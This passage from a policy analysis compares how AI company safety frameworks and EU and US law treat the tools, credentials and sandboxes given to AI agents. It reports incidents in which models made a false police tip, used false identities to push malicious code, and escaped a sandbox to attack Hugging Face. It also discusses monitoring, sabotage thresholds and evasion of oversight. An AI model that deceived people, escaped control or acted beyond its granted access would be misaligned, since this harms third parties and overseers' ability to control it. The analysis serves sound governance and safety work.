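Security rules at least slow the expansion of access. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for large organisations so that their administrators had time to review it. Administrators can also turn it off for everyone in their organisation. But strict rules can backfire. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

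In everyday software work, the pressure to widen access is probably stronger than the pressure to restrict it. The person who finds a limit annoying can often remove it in seconds, while lawyers, insurers and security staff act more slowly and may not know that anything has changed. The balance should be different at an electricity company, where fewer people can grant access and a mistake could do far more harm than waiting for approval.

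### When developers withdraw access

Developers can also cut access suddenly. In October 2026, after incidents that included a false tip to police about an unsolved murder, Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the company had already done this for some of the riskiest cybersecurity tests. The wider cut will last until Anthropic confirms that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour.

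Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the false tip while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A threshold based on advanced capabilities would probably not have prevented this, but removing the model's internet access would have.

Auto mode also took away some access. While it is on, Claude Code ignores rules that approve almost any command in advance, because they would let the agent bypass the new check. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

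These cases show that developers will accept some inconvenience to narrow access. But the strictest restrictions, including OpenAI's decision to train models offline, apply to the developers' own systems and don't remove a browser or password from an agent that a customer already runs. Anthropic's cut is also explicitly temporary. A forecaster should expect some reversals, but shouldn't assume that customers will adopt the caution a company shows in its own laboratory.

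### What a forecaster could track

Several published figures could become useful series if somebody collected them regularly in the same way:

| Measure | Published figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for the most experienced | One product, before auto mode became the default |
| Tool calls with a person involved | 73% on Anthropic's API | A model's estimate, which tends to be too high |
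| Actions that can't be undone | 0.8% of tool calls on the same API | Can't separate real use from tests |
| Downloads that are action tools | 65% | Counts installations, not use |
| Agents with documented isolation | 9 of 30 | Public documents only |

Even a small share of irreversible actions can add up. An agent that makes 500 tool calls a day, 0.8% of which can't be undone, takes four irreversible actions a day.

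Nobody appears to publish some of the most useful numbers, including the share of actions across several developers that have no human or automated check, the share of agents with live credentials, and the number of agents that control physical equipment in critical infrastructure. There is also no regular count of how often companies withdraw access.

The average rate at which users skip approval can fall when new users join, even if nobody becomes more cautious. Suppose experienced users skip approval in 40% of sessions and new users in 20%. If equally active new users double the total, the average falls from 40% to 30%. This matters in practice because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has also more than doubled since late 2025.

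Following the same deployers over time would avoid this problem. It would also show how quickly access widens and how often it narrows again. Let w be the chance that a deployer with narrow access widens it in a given month, and n the chance that one with wide access narrows it. If both stay constant and everyone starts with narrow access, the share with wide access after t months is

[w/(w + n)] × [1 − (1 − w − n)^t].

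With w at 10% and n at 2%, about 65% of deployers have wide access after a year. If more frequent incidents tripled n to 6%, the figure would still be about 55%, because withdrawals make little difference at first, when few deployers have wide access. Halving w to 5%, with n at 2%, would reduce the figure to about 42%. Rules that delay the first grant of access may therefore limit wide access more in that year than rules that make it easier to withdraw.

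For critical infrastructure, a regulator would learn more from a register of what each company lets AI agents do than from an average across companies. If 200 electricity companies let agents read their sensors and one lets an agent operate its switches, the share giving agents control is only 0.5%, but the regulator needs to know which company it is.

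## How company safety frameworks treat access

An AI developer usually knows more than a regulator about where its models run and what they can access. Its safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. This policy determines how far the developer has to act on what it knows. A framework can make access part of the threshold, so that a model with more access needs more safeguards. It can also specify which tools a model has during testing, or use limits on access as safeguards.

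Anthropic and OpenAI both use limits on what a system can access as safeguards. Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on how much access a system already has. Neither company promises to reassess a released model every time somebody gives it more access.

### Anthropic's usage threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It lists four thresholds in a table under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Anthropic introduced that heading in version 3.0, its February rewrite of the policy.

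Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and depend on what a model could help people do. Another concerns automated research. The fourth is the usage threshold. Version 3.0 called it "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", and version 3.4 calls it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but the definition is the same. It applies to AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

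- People rely on them heavily.
- They have "extensive access to sensitive assets".
- They have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to act deceptively.

The conditions for Anthropic's threshold must together make it plausible that AI systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because those systems could interfere with their successors' training or with evidence about their own safety. It may later apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings.

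Two companies could therefore run the same model, and only one would cross the threshold. The capability condition is also fairly easy to meet. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 used false identities to press for the approval of malicious code, so it presumably has at least a moderate capacity for deception. For models like that, crossing the threshold depends mostly on access and on how much people rely on them.

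Once a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the system's developer make a strong argument that it won't carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest largely on what the system cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of code review, monitoring, limits on access, and evidence that the system has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

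This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. For this threshold, it plans to describe its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. It expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it. Crossing the threshold therefore requires Anthropic to report on the risk, but not to pause or to revoke any particular credential a model holds.

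### What the Risk Reports must cover

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", regardless of its test scores.

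That wording has been in place since version 3.0, but the rules around it have changed. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model belonged in the reports, and it explicitly included models doing large-scale autonomous research. Version 3.4 keeps a 30-day rule, but the rule applies when Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, and it no longer refers back to autonomous research. Anthropic may intend the rule to work the same way, but a reader can't be sure.

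The difference matters because the regular reports can be six months apart, and each only has to cover models and activities up to a cutoff as much as 30 days before publication. If Anthropic expanded a model's access the day after the cutoff, and the 30-day rule didn't apply, the change might not appear in a report for about seven months.

Outsiders can use the reports to notice afterwards that limits on access have weakened. If Anthropic lists a sandbox as a safeguard, it must either keep using it as described or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. However, these commitments don't require the company to assess a change before making it.

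### Anthropic's thresholds for automated research

Until 2026, Anthropic's thresholds for AI research depended on a model's abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up (Anthropic, 2026).

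The danger behind the lower level already depended on access. According to a note on version 2.2, Anthropic's main worry at this level was AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and generally not thieves stealing the weights. An AI system can't sabotage the company unless the company lets it work on something worth sabotaging. The threshold tested for the ability to do research as a stand-in for this danger.

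In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, it released version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold and introduced the usage threshold.

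This seems a reasonable response when test results are uncertain. A company that can't tell whether its model could replace a junior researcher can still find out whether the model can edit training code or delete safety results.

The remaining research threshold has also changed. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic's version 3.4 offers two ways to reach it:

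1. Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
2. It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The first depends on ability, while the second depends partly on access, because agents can't speed up research at a company that won't let them run experiments.

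Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power increases threefold and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined increase of 9 times. At double the rate, the increase would be 81 times. METR's October assessment of Anthropic allowed for anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, so even a careful outside assessment couldn't settle whether the company had doubled its rate. If METR was measuring the same thing, that range corresponds to an increase of between 17 and 729 times in Anthropic's example.

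The second route can also miss extensive use of AI. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its normal rate, and AI agents bring it back to normal. The agents would account for half of all progress, and would probably need wide access, but the overall rate wouldn't have doubled. Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly to make clear that this case doesn't count, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The usage threshold could still apply to those agents, which is a good reason to have both thresholds.

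### Tools in OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each area, a model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and generally needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

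Tools appear in the definitions of two of the Critical levels. In biology, a model can qualify if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human help. In cybersecurity, a "tool-augmented model" can qualify if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Both definitions set thresholds for absolute capability, even though they specify the kind of access the model would need. They apply whether or not anyone has connected the model to those tools, so OpenAI couldn't bring a model below the Critical level in biology by keeping it away from laboratory robots.

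The thresholds for AI that improves AI are closer to usage thresholds. A model has High capability if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That impact depends on whether researchers use the model and what they let it do.

The Critical level in this area has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a model that, for several months, keeps producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A highly capable agent with no computing power to run experiments could meet the leading indicator but not the lagging one.

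OpenAI also says models should be tested at their highest-capability settings, using a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further, as an attacker could. One set of biology tests includes checking whether a model can use tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do because scaffolds keep improving.

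This is close to the testing that the argument for capability thresholds requires. But "the best scaffolds" doesn't specify which networks or accounts the model can use. If OpenAI tested a model with every tool it could reasonably get, the result would still hold when a customer added one of those tools, but if the test was offline, adding the same tool could take the model well beyond what OpenAI had measured.

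### Limits on access as safeguards at OpenAI

For models that might cause harm on their own, the framework allows OpenAI to argue that the model lacks the channels to do so. Safeguards that could support this argument include limits on internet access, tools, credentials and files, and on what the model can carry over between sessions.

OpenAI suggests checking these limits with "canary evaluations", in which testers see whether the model can get past simpler, weaker versions of the controls. If it can't, the real controls should be safer still. This is a sensible way to measure the chance that a model defeats a working sandbox, but it doesn't cover the chance that somebody has left the sandbox open by mistake, which is how Claude reached real organisations' systems during Anthropic's cyber tests. OpenAI would still have to check the sandbox's configuration separately.

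One of OpenAI's safeguard rules depends on both a model's capability and how widely it is used. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys it at large scale internally. The framework's reason is that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could prevent OpenAI from tracking any other risk. The rule wouldn't apply to a strong hacking model that a few researchers use occasionally, but it would apply if thousands of copies were working inside the company.

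Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, was the first real test of the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, says the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains this in terms of what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", which confirms that the threshold concerns the access a model could be given.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on Astra after finding that the model might meet the Critical threshold. On August 18, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, it still used the existing Critical level when it classified Astra.

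The Hugging Face breach also showed a weakness in safeguards that depend on estimated capability. Pachocki said OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that covered any model running code during a cyber test would have applied regardless of that estimate.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules, as Constantin describes them, depend on both capability and access. The rules require monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol. Since August 7, monitoring has also covered all use of tools by one particular model, Astra. A less capable model using the same tools might still go unmonitored, so OpenAI has to judge correctly which models are dangerous.

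*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its move to offline training in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the following month, organises safeguards by deployment context. The company relies on sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release.

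This makes access much more prominent in OpenAI's safeguards. An offline model can still be Critical, so the Critical level is not a usage threshold. Limits on access are part of OpenAI's response once a model crosses the threshold, as Koessler and colleagues' definition allows.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 differ more in what they measure. The companies may have changed the details since.

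Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two levels for AI research. The acceleration level applied to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. A model reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Most of the framework's other levels also depended on what a model could do or help somebody do.

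A model in storage could therefore reach only the automation level. A model that can't replace any whole team might reach only the acceleration level if Google gave it to every researcher with access to the company's code and computers.

The wording "has been used" also delays the warning. Suppose the rate of progress doubles in January, and it takes six months of data to confirm the change. By July, the company has already made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old rate. Anthropic's version avoids some of this delay because it also counts acceleration that the company expects. But expectations are easier to dispute than records, so the earlier warning leaves more room for judgement.

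Meta's Frontier AI Framework based its risk thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophic outcome, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. A model counted as critical only if Meta also couldn't mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment, so the threshold depended partly on how Meta planned to release the model. A model might be acceptable behind Meta's own controls but critical if the company planned to publish the weights.

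xAI's Risk Management Framework used numerical limits on behaviour. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but they concern what a model is willing to say. They don't change when somebody gives the model a password.

| Company and version | Is access part of a threshold? | Where else does access appear? |
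|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; indirectly for automated research | In recommended safeguards, and in which internal models the Risk Reports cover |
| OpenAI, April 2025, with later safeguards | Potential access, in biology and cybersecurity; actual use, in part, for AI that improves AI | In test conditions and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Indirectly, for the acceleration of AI research | In extra review before large-scale internal use of models that reach the research levels |
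| Meta, 2025 | Yes, through the proposed deployment | In the choice of how to release a model |
| xAI, 2025 | No | In reserving some functions for trusted users |

Anthropic's policy is also the least specific about test conditions. Anthropic says it can't yet describe in detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier version of the policy required testers to match the effort that adversaries would probably make, which implies giving the model the tools that adversaries would have. The current version leaves such choices to each Risk Report, so readers have to check those reports to learn what the model could access.

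### A released model gets new credentials

After a developer has tested and released a model, someone may give it live credentials and an open network connection. Whether this leads to a new assessment depends largely on who makes the change. A customer might connect its own copy of the agent, the developer might launch a feature that lets every customer do so, or the developer might give more access to the agents it uses internally.

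OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the EU. It covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses.

| Who widens access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | Nothing specific; the next Risk Report covers the model anyway | Probably nothing, unless OpenAI learns that the model's use has materially increased the risk |
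| The developer, for all customers | No early update unless it releases a significantly more capable model | A new assessment if the change is significant enough to make the old reports inapplicable |
| The developer, for its own agents | An analysis within 30 days if it determines that the risk significantly exceeds what it has already analysed | A new assessment if the old reports no longer apply, or if the agent substantially advances the frontier |

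Under its rule for released models, Anthropic publishes an early analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. A new connection to customers' servers wouldn't normally require an early analysis, because the model is the same.

Anthropic's rule for internal models depends on risk, so wider access could trigger it. But the rule is ambiguous if Anthropic has already analysed the model. It compares an internal model's risk with that of "all models" in earlier analyses, which would include the same model with less access. On a sensible reading, Anthropic would compare the new risk with the risk it described before. On a stricter reading, the rule might apply only to a different model, so giving the same model new credentials would never trigger it.

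OpenAI's 2025 framework is clearer. It covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that means earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers train the model further, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. The deployment must also have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address.

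Giving a model live credentials could make OpenAI's earlier assessments outdated in two ways. If OpenAI had tested the model without them, the capability results might no longer apply. If OpenAI had argued that the model was safe because it had few credentials, the safeguards report would no longer apply, even if the capability results did. A small change would have neither effect, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

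For models covered by EU law, OpenAI also promises to reassess the risk and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the original basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples include cases where a model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's own systems, materially increases the risk. This could cover all three kinds of change, but only if OpenAI knows about them, and it may not find out that a customer has pasted a server password into an agent's instructions.

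OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. A model could therefore gain access to thousands of companies' servers during those six months, without getting any better at programming, and its report might not be updated unless the event-based rule required it.

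A more promising provision requires OpenAI to document why it considers a risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. For example, OpenAI could write that its conclusion assumes the model has no unsupervised access to live payment systems. A customer, auditor or regulator could then tell when that assumption no longer held. The framework doesn't explicitly require every justification to list access conditions.

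The wording of the other companies' thresholds suggests how they would treat wider access. Under Google DeepMind's acceleration level, giving research agents wider access would count only after it had sped up research. Meta's threshold refers to a proposed deployment, so a substantially different deployment ought to require a new judgement. xAI's two limits depend on which questions the model refuses and how many lies it tells, and wider access would change neither.

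Sharkey and colleagues' proposal is much stricter because it would require an audit before any expansion of a system's affordances. OpenAI's framework comes closest, but it covers only significant changes and leaves the decision to the company. Under its own rule, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model is riskier. This is useful to outsiders, but the model may already have had the access for weeks.

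But the audit requirement would be unworkable if it applied to every customer. If 5,000 companies each changed an agent's access ten times a year, auditors would have 50,000 changes to review, which at one week each would take more than 950 person-years of work annually. Auditors would have to approve types of access in advance, such as reading files in a single project, and examine individual changes only when they went beyond an approved type. A developer could do the same for features it offers to all customers, and require a new audit before its own agents gained access to model weights, training code or safety tests.

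### Who decides that access is extensive?

Critics can reasonably object that a usage threshold lets a developer decide whether its own agents have enough access to meet it, even though the developer benefits from giving them that access. Anthropic's version uses words such as "extensive", "sensitive" and "plausible", without numbers.

Anthropic acknowledges that one company's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It writes that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether their arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report.

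Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the published version omits important information. Crossing the usage threshold doesn't trigger this requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can ask for a review at any time. An outside organisation also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

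Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Some of them presumably know what its agents can access and could challenge a misleading description. This is a real check, but they would be criticising their own employer.

Defenders of usage thresholds can reply that capability thresholds also depend on the developer's judgement. Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's underestimate of the model that escaped both show this. Using capability thresholds also doesn't make OpenAI's decisions more independent, because its leadership still appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice, although the company's board can reverse the decision.

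Outside evaluators such as METR or AISI can test a released model and publish results that contradict its developer's, but they can't see which of the developer's internal agents hold credentials unless the developer shows them. Outside inspection is therefore more necessary for a usage threshold on internal systems than for a capability threshold on released models.

A developer could also stay below a usage threshold by dividing access among its agents. Suppose a company has ten copies of a model, and each can edit a different tenth of the company's training code. No single copy has extensive access, but together they can change all of the code, and a flaw they share could make them all misbehave in the same way. Anthropic's wording uses the plural "AI systems", so it could cover this case, but it includes no method for adding up access across copies.

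The best argument for usage thresholds is that they give companies a reason to restrict access. A company can bring a system back below Anthropic's usage threshold by removing its access to sensitive assets, whereas a model that crosses a pure capability threshold stays above it however much the company restricts its access. Removing access is usually much faster than making the model less capable, and it reduces the danger directly. A usage threshold also lets a company use the same model for low-risk work without the full set of safeguards.

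That reward also gives developers a reason to define access narrowly. A developer could limit this by publishing a list of the assets it considers sensitive, such as model weights, training code, safety test results and the controls on its monitoring systems. For each, it could record how many agents can read or change it, and how many changes go through without human review. An outside inspector could compare those records with the actual permissions on the company's servers. People would still disagree about how much access is "extensive", but they would be working from the same numbers.

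## What EU and US rules say about access

The law can take some of these decisions away from developers. The EU and several US states now regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, and they mainly use training compute to decide which models the rules apply to. For those models, EU rules cover tools and other affordances in detail, while California and New York leave most of that to the developer's own framework.

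### Two routes in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A provider is, broadly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, places a model in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

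When the Commission considers a designation, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The first few, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output. The examples in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, also include the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission writes in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

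Compute therefore serves as a simple first filter, and the Commission can designate models that the filter misses. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, then gives it a browser, a command line and payment accounts, and sells it to thousands of businesses. The Commission could treat the tools and the number of users as evidence that the model's impact matches that of larger models, but it would still have to find that equivalence; the tools alone wouldn't be enough. The presumption takes no account of access, so it applies to a model above the threshold even if the provider keeps it in a sandbox.

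The phrase "the tools it has access to" is unclear because a model sold to thousands of businesses can have different tools at each one. The Commission could consider the tools in the provider's own product, those a typical customer gives the model, or those the most permissive customer does. It describes its thinking on AI agents as "only preliminary".

### Access in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how providers can show that they comply with the Act. Relying on the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

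Providers must define the chapter's thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers, "in terms of model capabilities", though they may add tendencies, risk estimates or other measures. Access matters more in how providers look for risks and test for them.

Appendix 1.3 lists the sources of risk that providers have to consider. Its list of capabilities includes using tools and controlling physical systems. A separate list, Appendix 1.3.3, begins with "access to tools", computing power, and "physical systems including critical infrastructure". A model that knows how to operate a robot arm therefore has one source of risk, and connecting it to the arm adds another. The second list also includes the level of human oversight and the number of users.

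Under Appendix 3.2, tests must match both what likely attackers could get out of the model and "the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". The provider has to consider the integrations it plans, as well as any already used with similar models if it knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. This is one of the Code's most useful requirements, because tests with a badly matched scaffold can miss an ability. But it might not cover a new kind of tool that nobody has yet connected to a similar model.

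Providers can skip some duties, such as outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor increases.
- There are "no known differences" in capabilities, affordances, safeguards or similar characteristics that could foreseeably cause "a material increase in the systemic risk".

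A slightly weaker model with live credentials could meet the benchmark condition but fail the last condition if the earlier model had only a sandbox. The word "known" leaves a gap because a provider may not know what its customers have connected to the model.

The glossary treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. In systemic risk assessments, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used, so a provider can't assess just the version with the fewest tools. For comparisons under Appendix 2.2, "model" means a single version, so a version with live credentials could fail a comparison with a sandboxed version even if both have the same weights.

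The Code also requires forecasts. For each risk with tiers, a provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. These are mostly capability forecasts, because the tiers are mostly capability thresholds. Signatories also agree that they should extrapolate "current adoption rates" when they identify risks. Combining the two would give something close to a joint forecast, but the Code doesn't require that.

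### A provider adds a payment tool

Suppose a provider has assessed and released an agent that drafts invoices, and now wants to let it send money. Under the Code, the provider must update its report on the model if the change materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include a material change in affordances through "access to additional tools".

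A tool that can pay ten approved suppliers up to €100 each probably isn't material, but one that can pay anyone might be, because the agent could rent servers, which would make a loss of control more likely. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every provider must assess, along with biological and similar weapons, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mistaken payments may cost customers a lot of money, but they would rarely be a systemic risk.

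If the change is material, the provider has to do the following before it releases the tool:

1. Identify the risks again, including scenarios that involve payments.
2. Test the model with equivalent tools. Outside evaluators must test it too, unless the model is similarly safe or the provider can't find qualified ones.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and add safeguards if they aren't.
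4. Update its report, which it must then share with the EU's AI Office, normally within five business days.

The provider can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still valid. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a material change could delay the release by about a month.

Under the Code, a provider must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. This makes it harder to avoid reassessment by adding many tools one at a time, each too minor to trigger it. The provider is exempt if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". The "and/or" is ambiguous, but it most naturally means that a new tool ends the exemption. OpenAI's framework seems looser on this point, because it doesn't require an update if capabilities haven't materially changed.

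### A customer adds it instead

The customer has no duties under this chapter, which applies only to providers of models. When the customer connects the payment tool, the provider must update its report only if the model's use or integrations have changed materially. It must do so within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the change. One customer's tool might not count as a material change for a model with thousands of customers, even if that customer is more reckless than the rest.

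If the provider had already tested the model with a payment tool, its assessment might still hold, and nobody would have to do anything.

The customer may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which the European Commission says also apply to agents. These rules classify many systems as high-risk based on their use in eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, so they are in effect usage thresholds. An agent that operates switches on a power grid could qualify as high-risk and need risk management, logs and human oversight, and substantially modifying it could require a new assessment. An agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't qualify.

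These duties do not yet apply, even to the grid. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use almost the same definitions (AGORA's unofficial copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

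| | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model in | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None for systemic risk | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Same as California |
| Can access bring a model in? | Yes, as one factor in a designation | No | No |
| Regular reports on internal use | No separate report | A summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule |
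| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |

Whether the California and New York laws apply depends only on compute and revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside both laws even if somebody connects it to a power grid, while the EU presumes that it has systemic risk. New York originally defined large developers by compute. An amendment switched the definition to revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

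A customer that adds a payment tool to a model has no duties under California's or New York's law. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only those who train frontier models. In New York, companies that only use or build on other companies' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

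A developer that adds the tool must publish a new transparency report only if it is releasing a "substantially modified version" of the model. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so a developer could conclude that a new tool leaves the model unmodified.

Both state laws cover internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. The quarterly summary requirements match across the two states, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but neither law requires the summaries to list what internal agents can access.

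The EU Code is less direct about internal use. It requires a full assessment before a provider puts a model on the market, but a model used only inside the company may get only lighter tests unless those reveal a problem. Providers can schedule the lighter tests for when a model's affordances change, which would suit research agents that gain access gradually.

State law can also cover access through companies' own policies, because both states require large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. Anthropic's usage threshold could therefore have some legal force, although it mostly commits the company to reporting. If Anthropic removed the threshold, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The drawback is that a company with precise commitments about access is easier to penalise than one with vague ones.

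The states and the EU also define reportable incidents differently. In both states, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident generally counts only if it does catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A sandbox escape that reaches another company's servers but hurts nobody might not qualify. Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable within five days even if nobody is injured.

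### Enforcement since August 2026

California has taken OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California then sued OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

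Much of California's case against OpenAI concerns access. In the complaint, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

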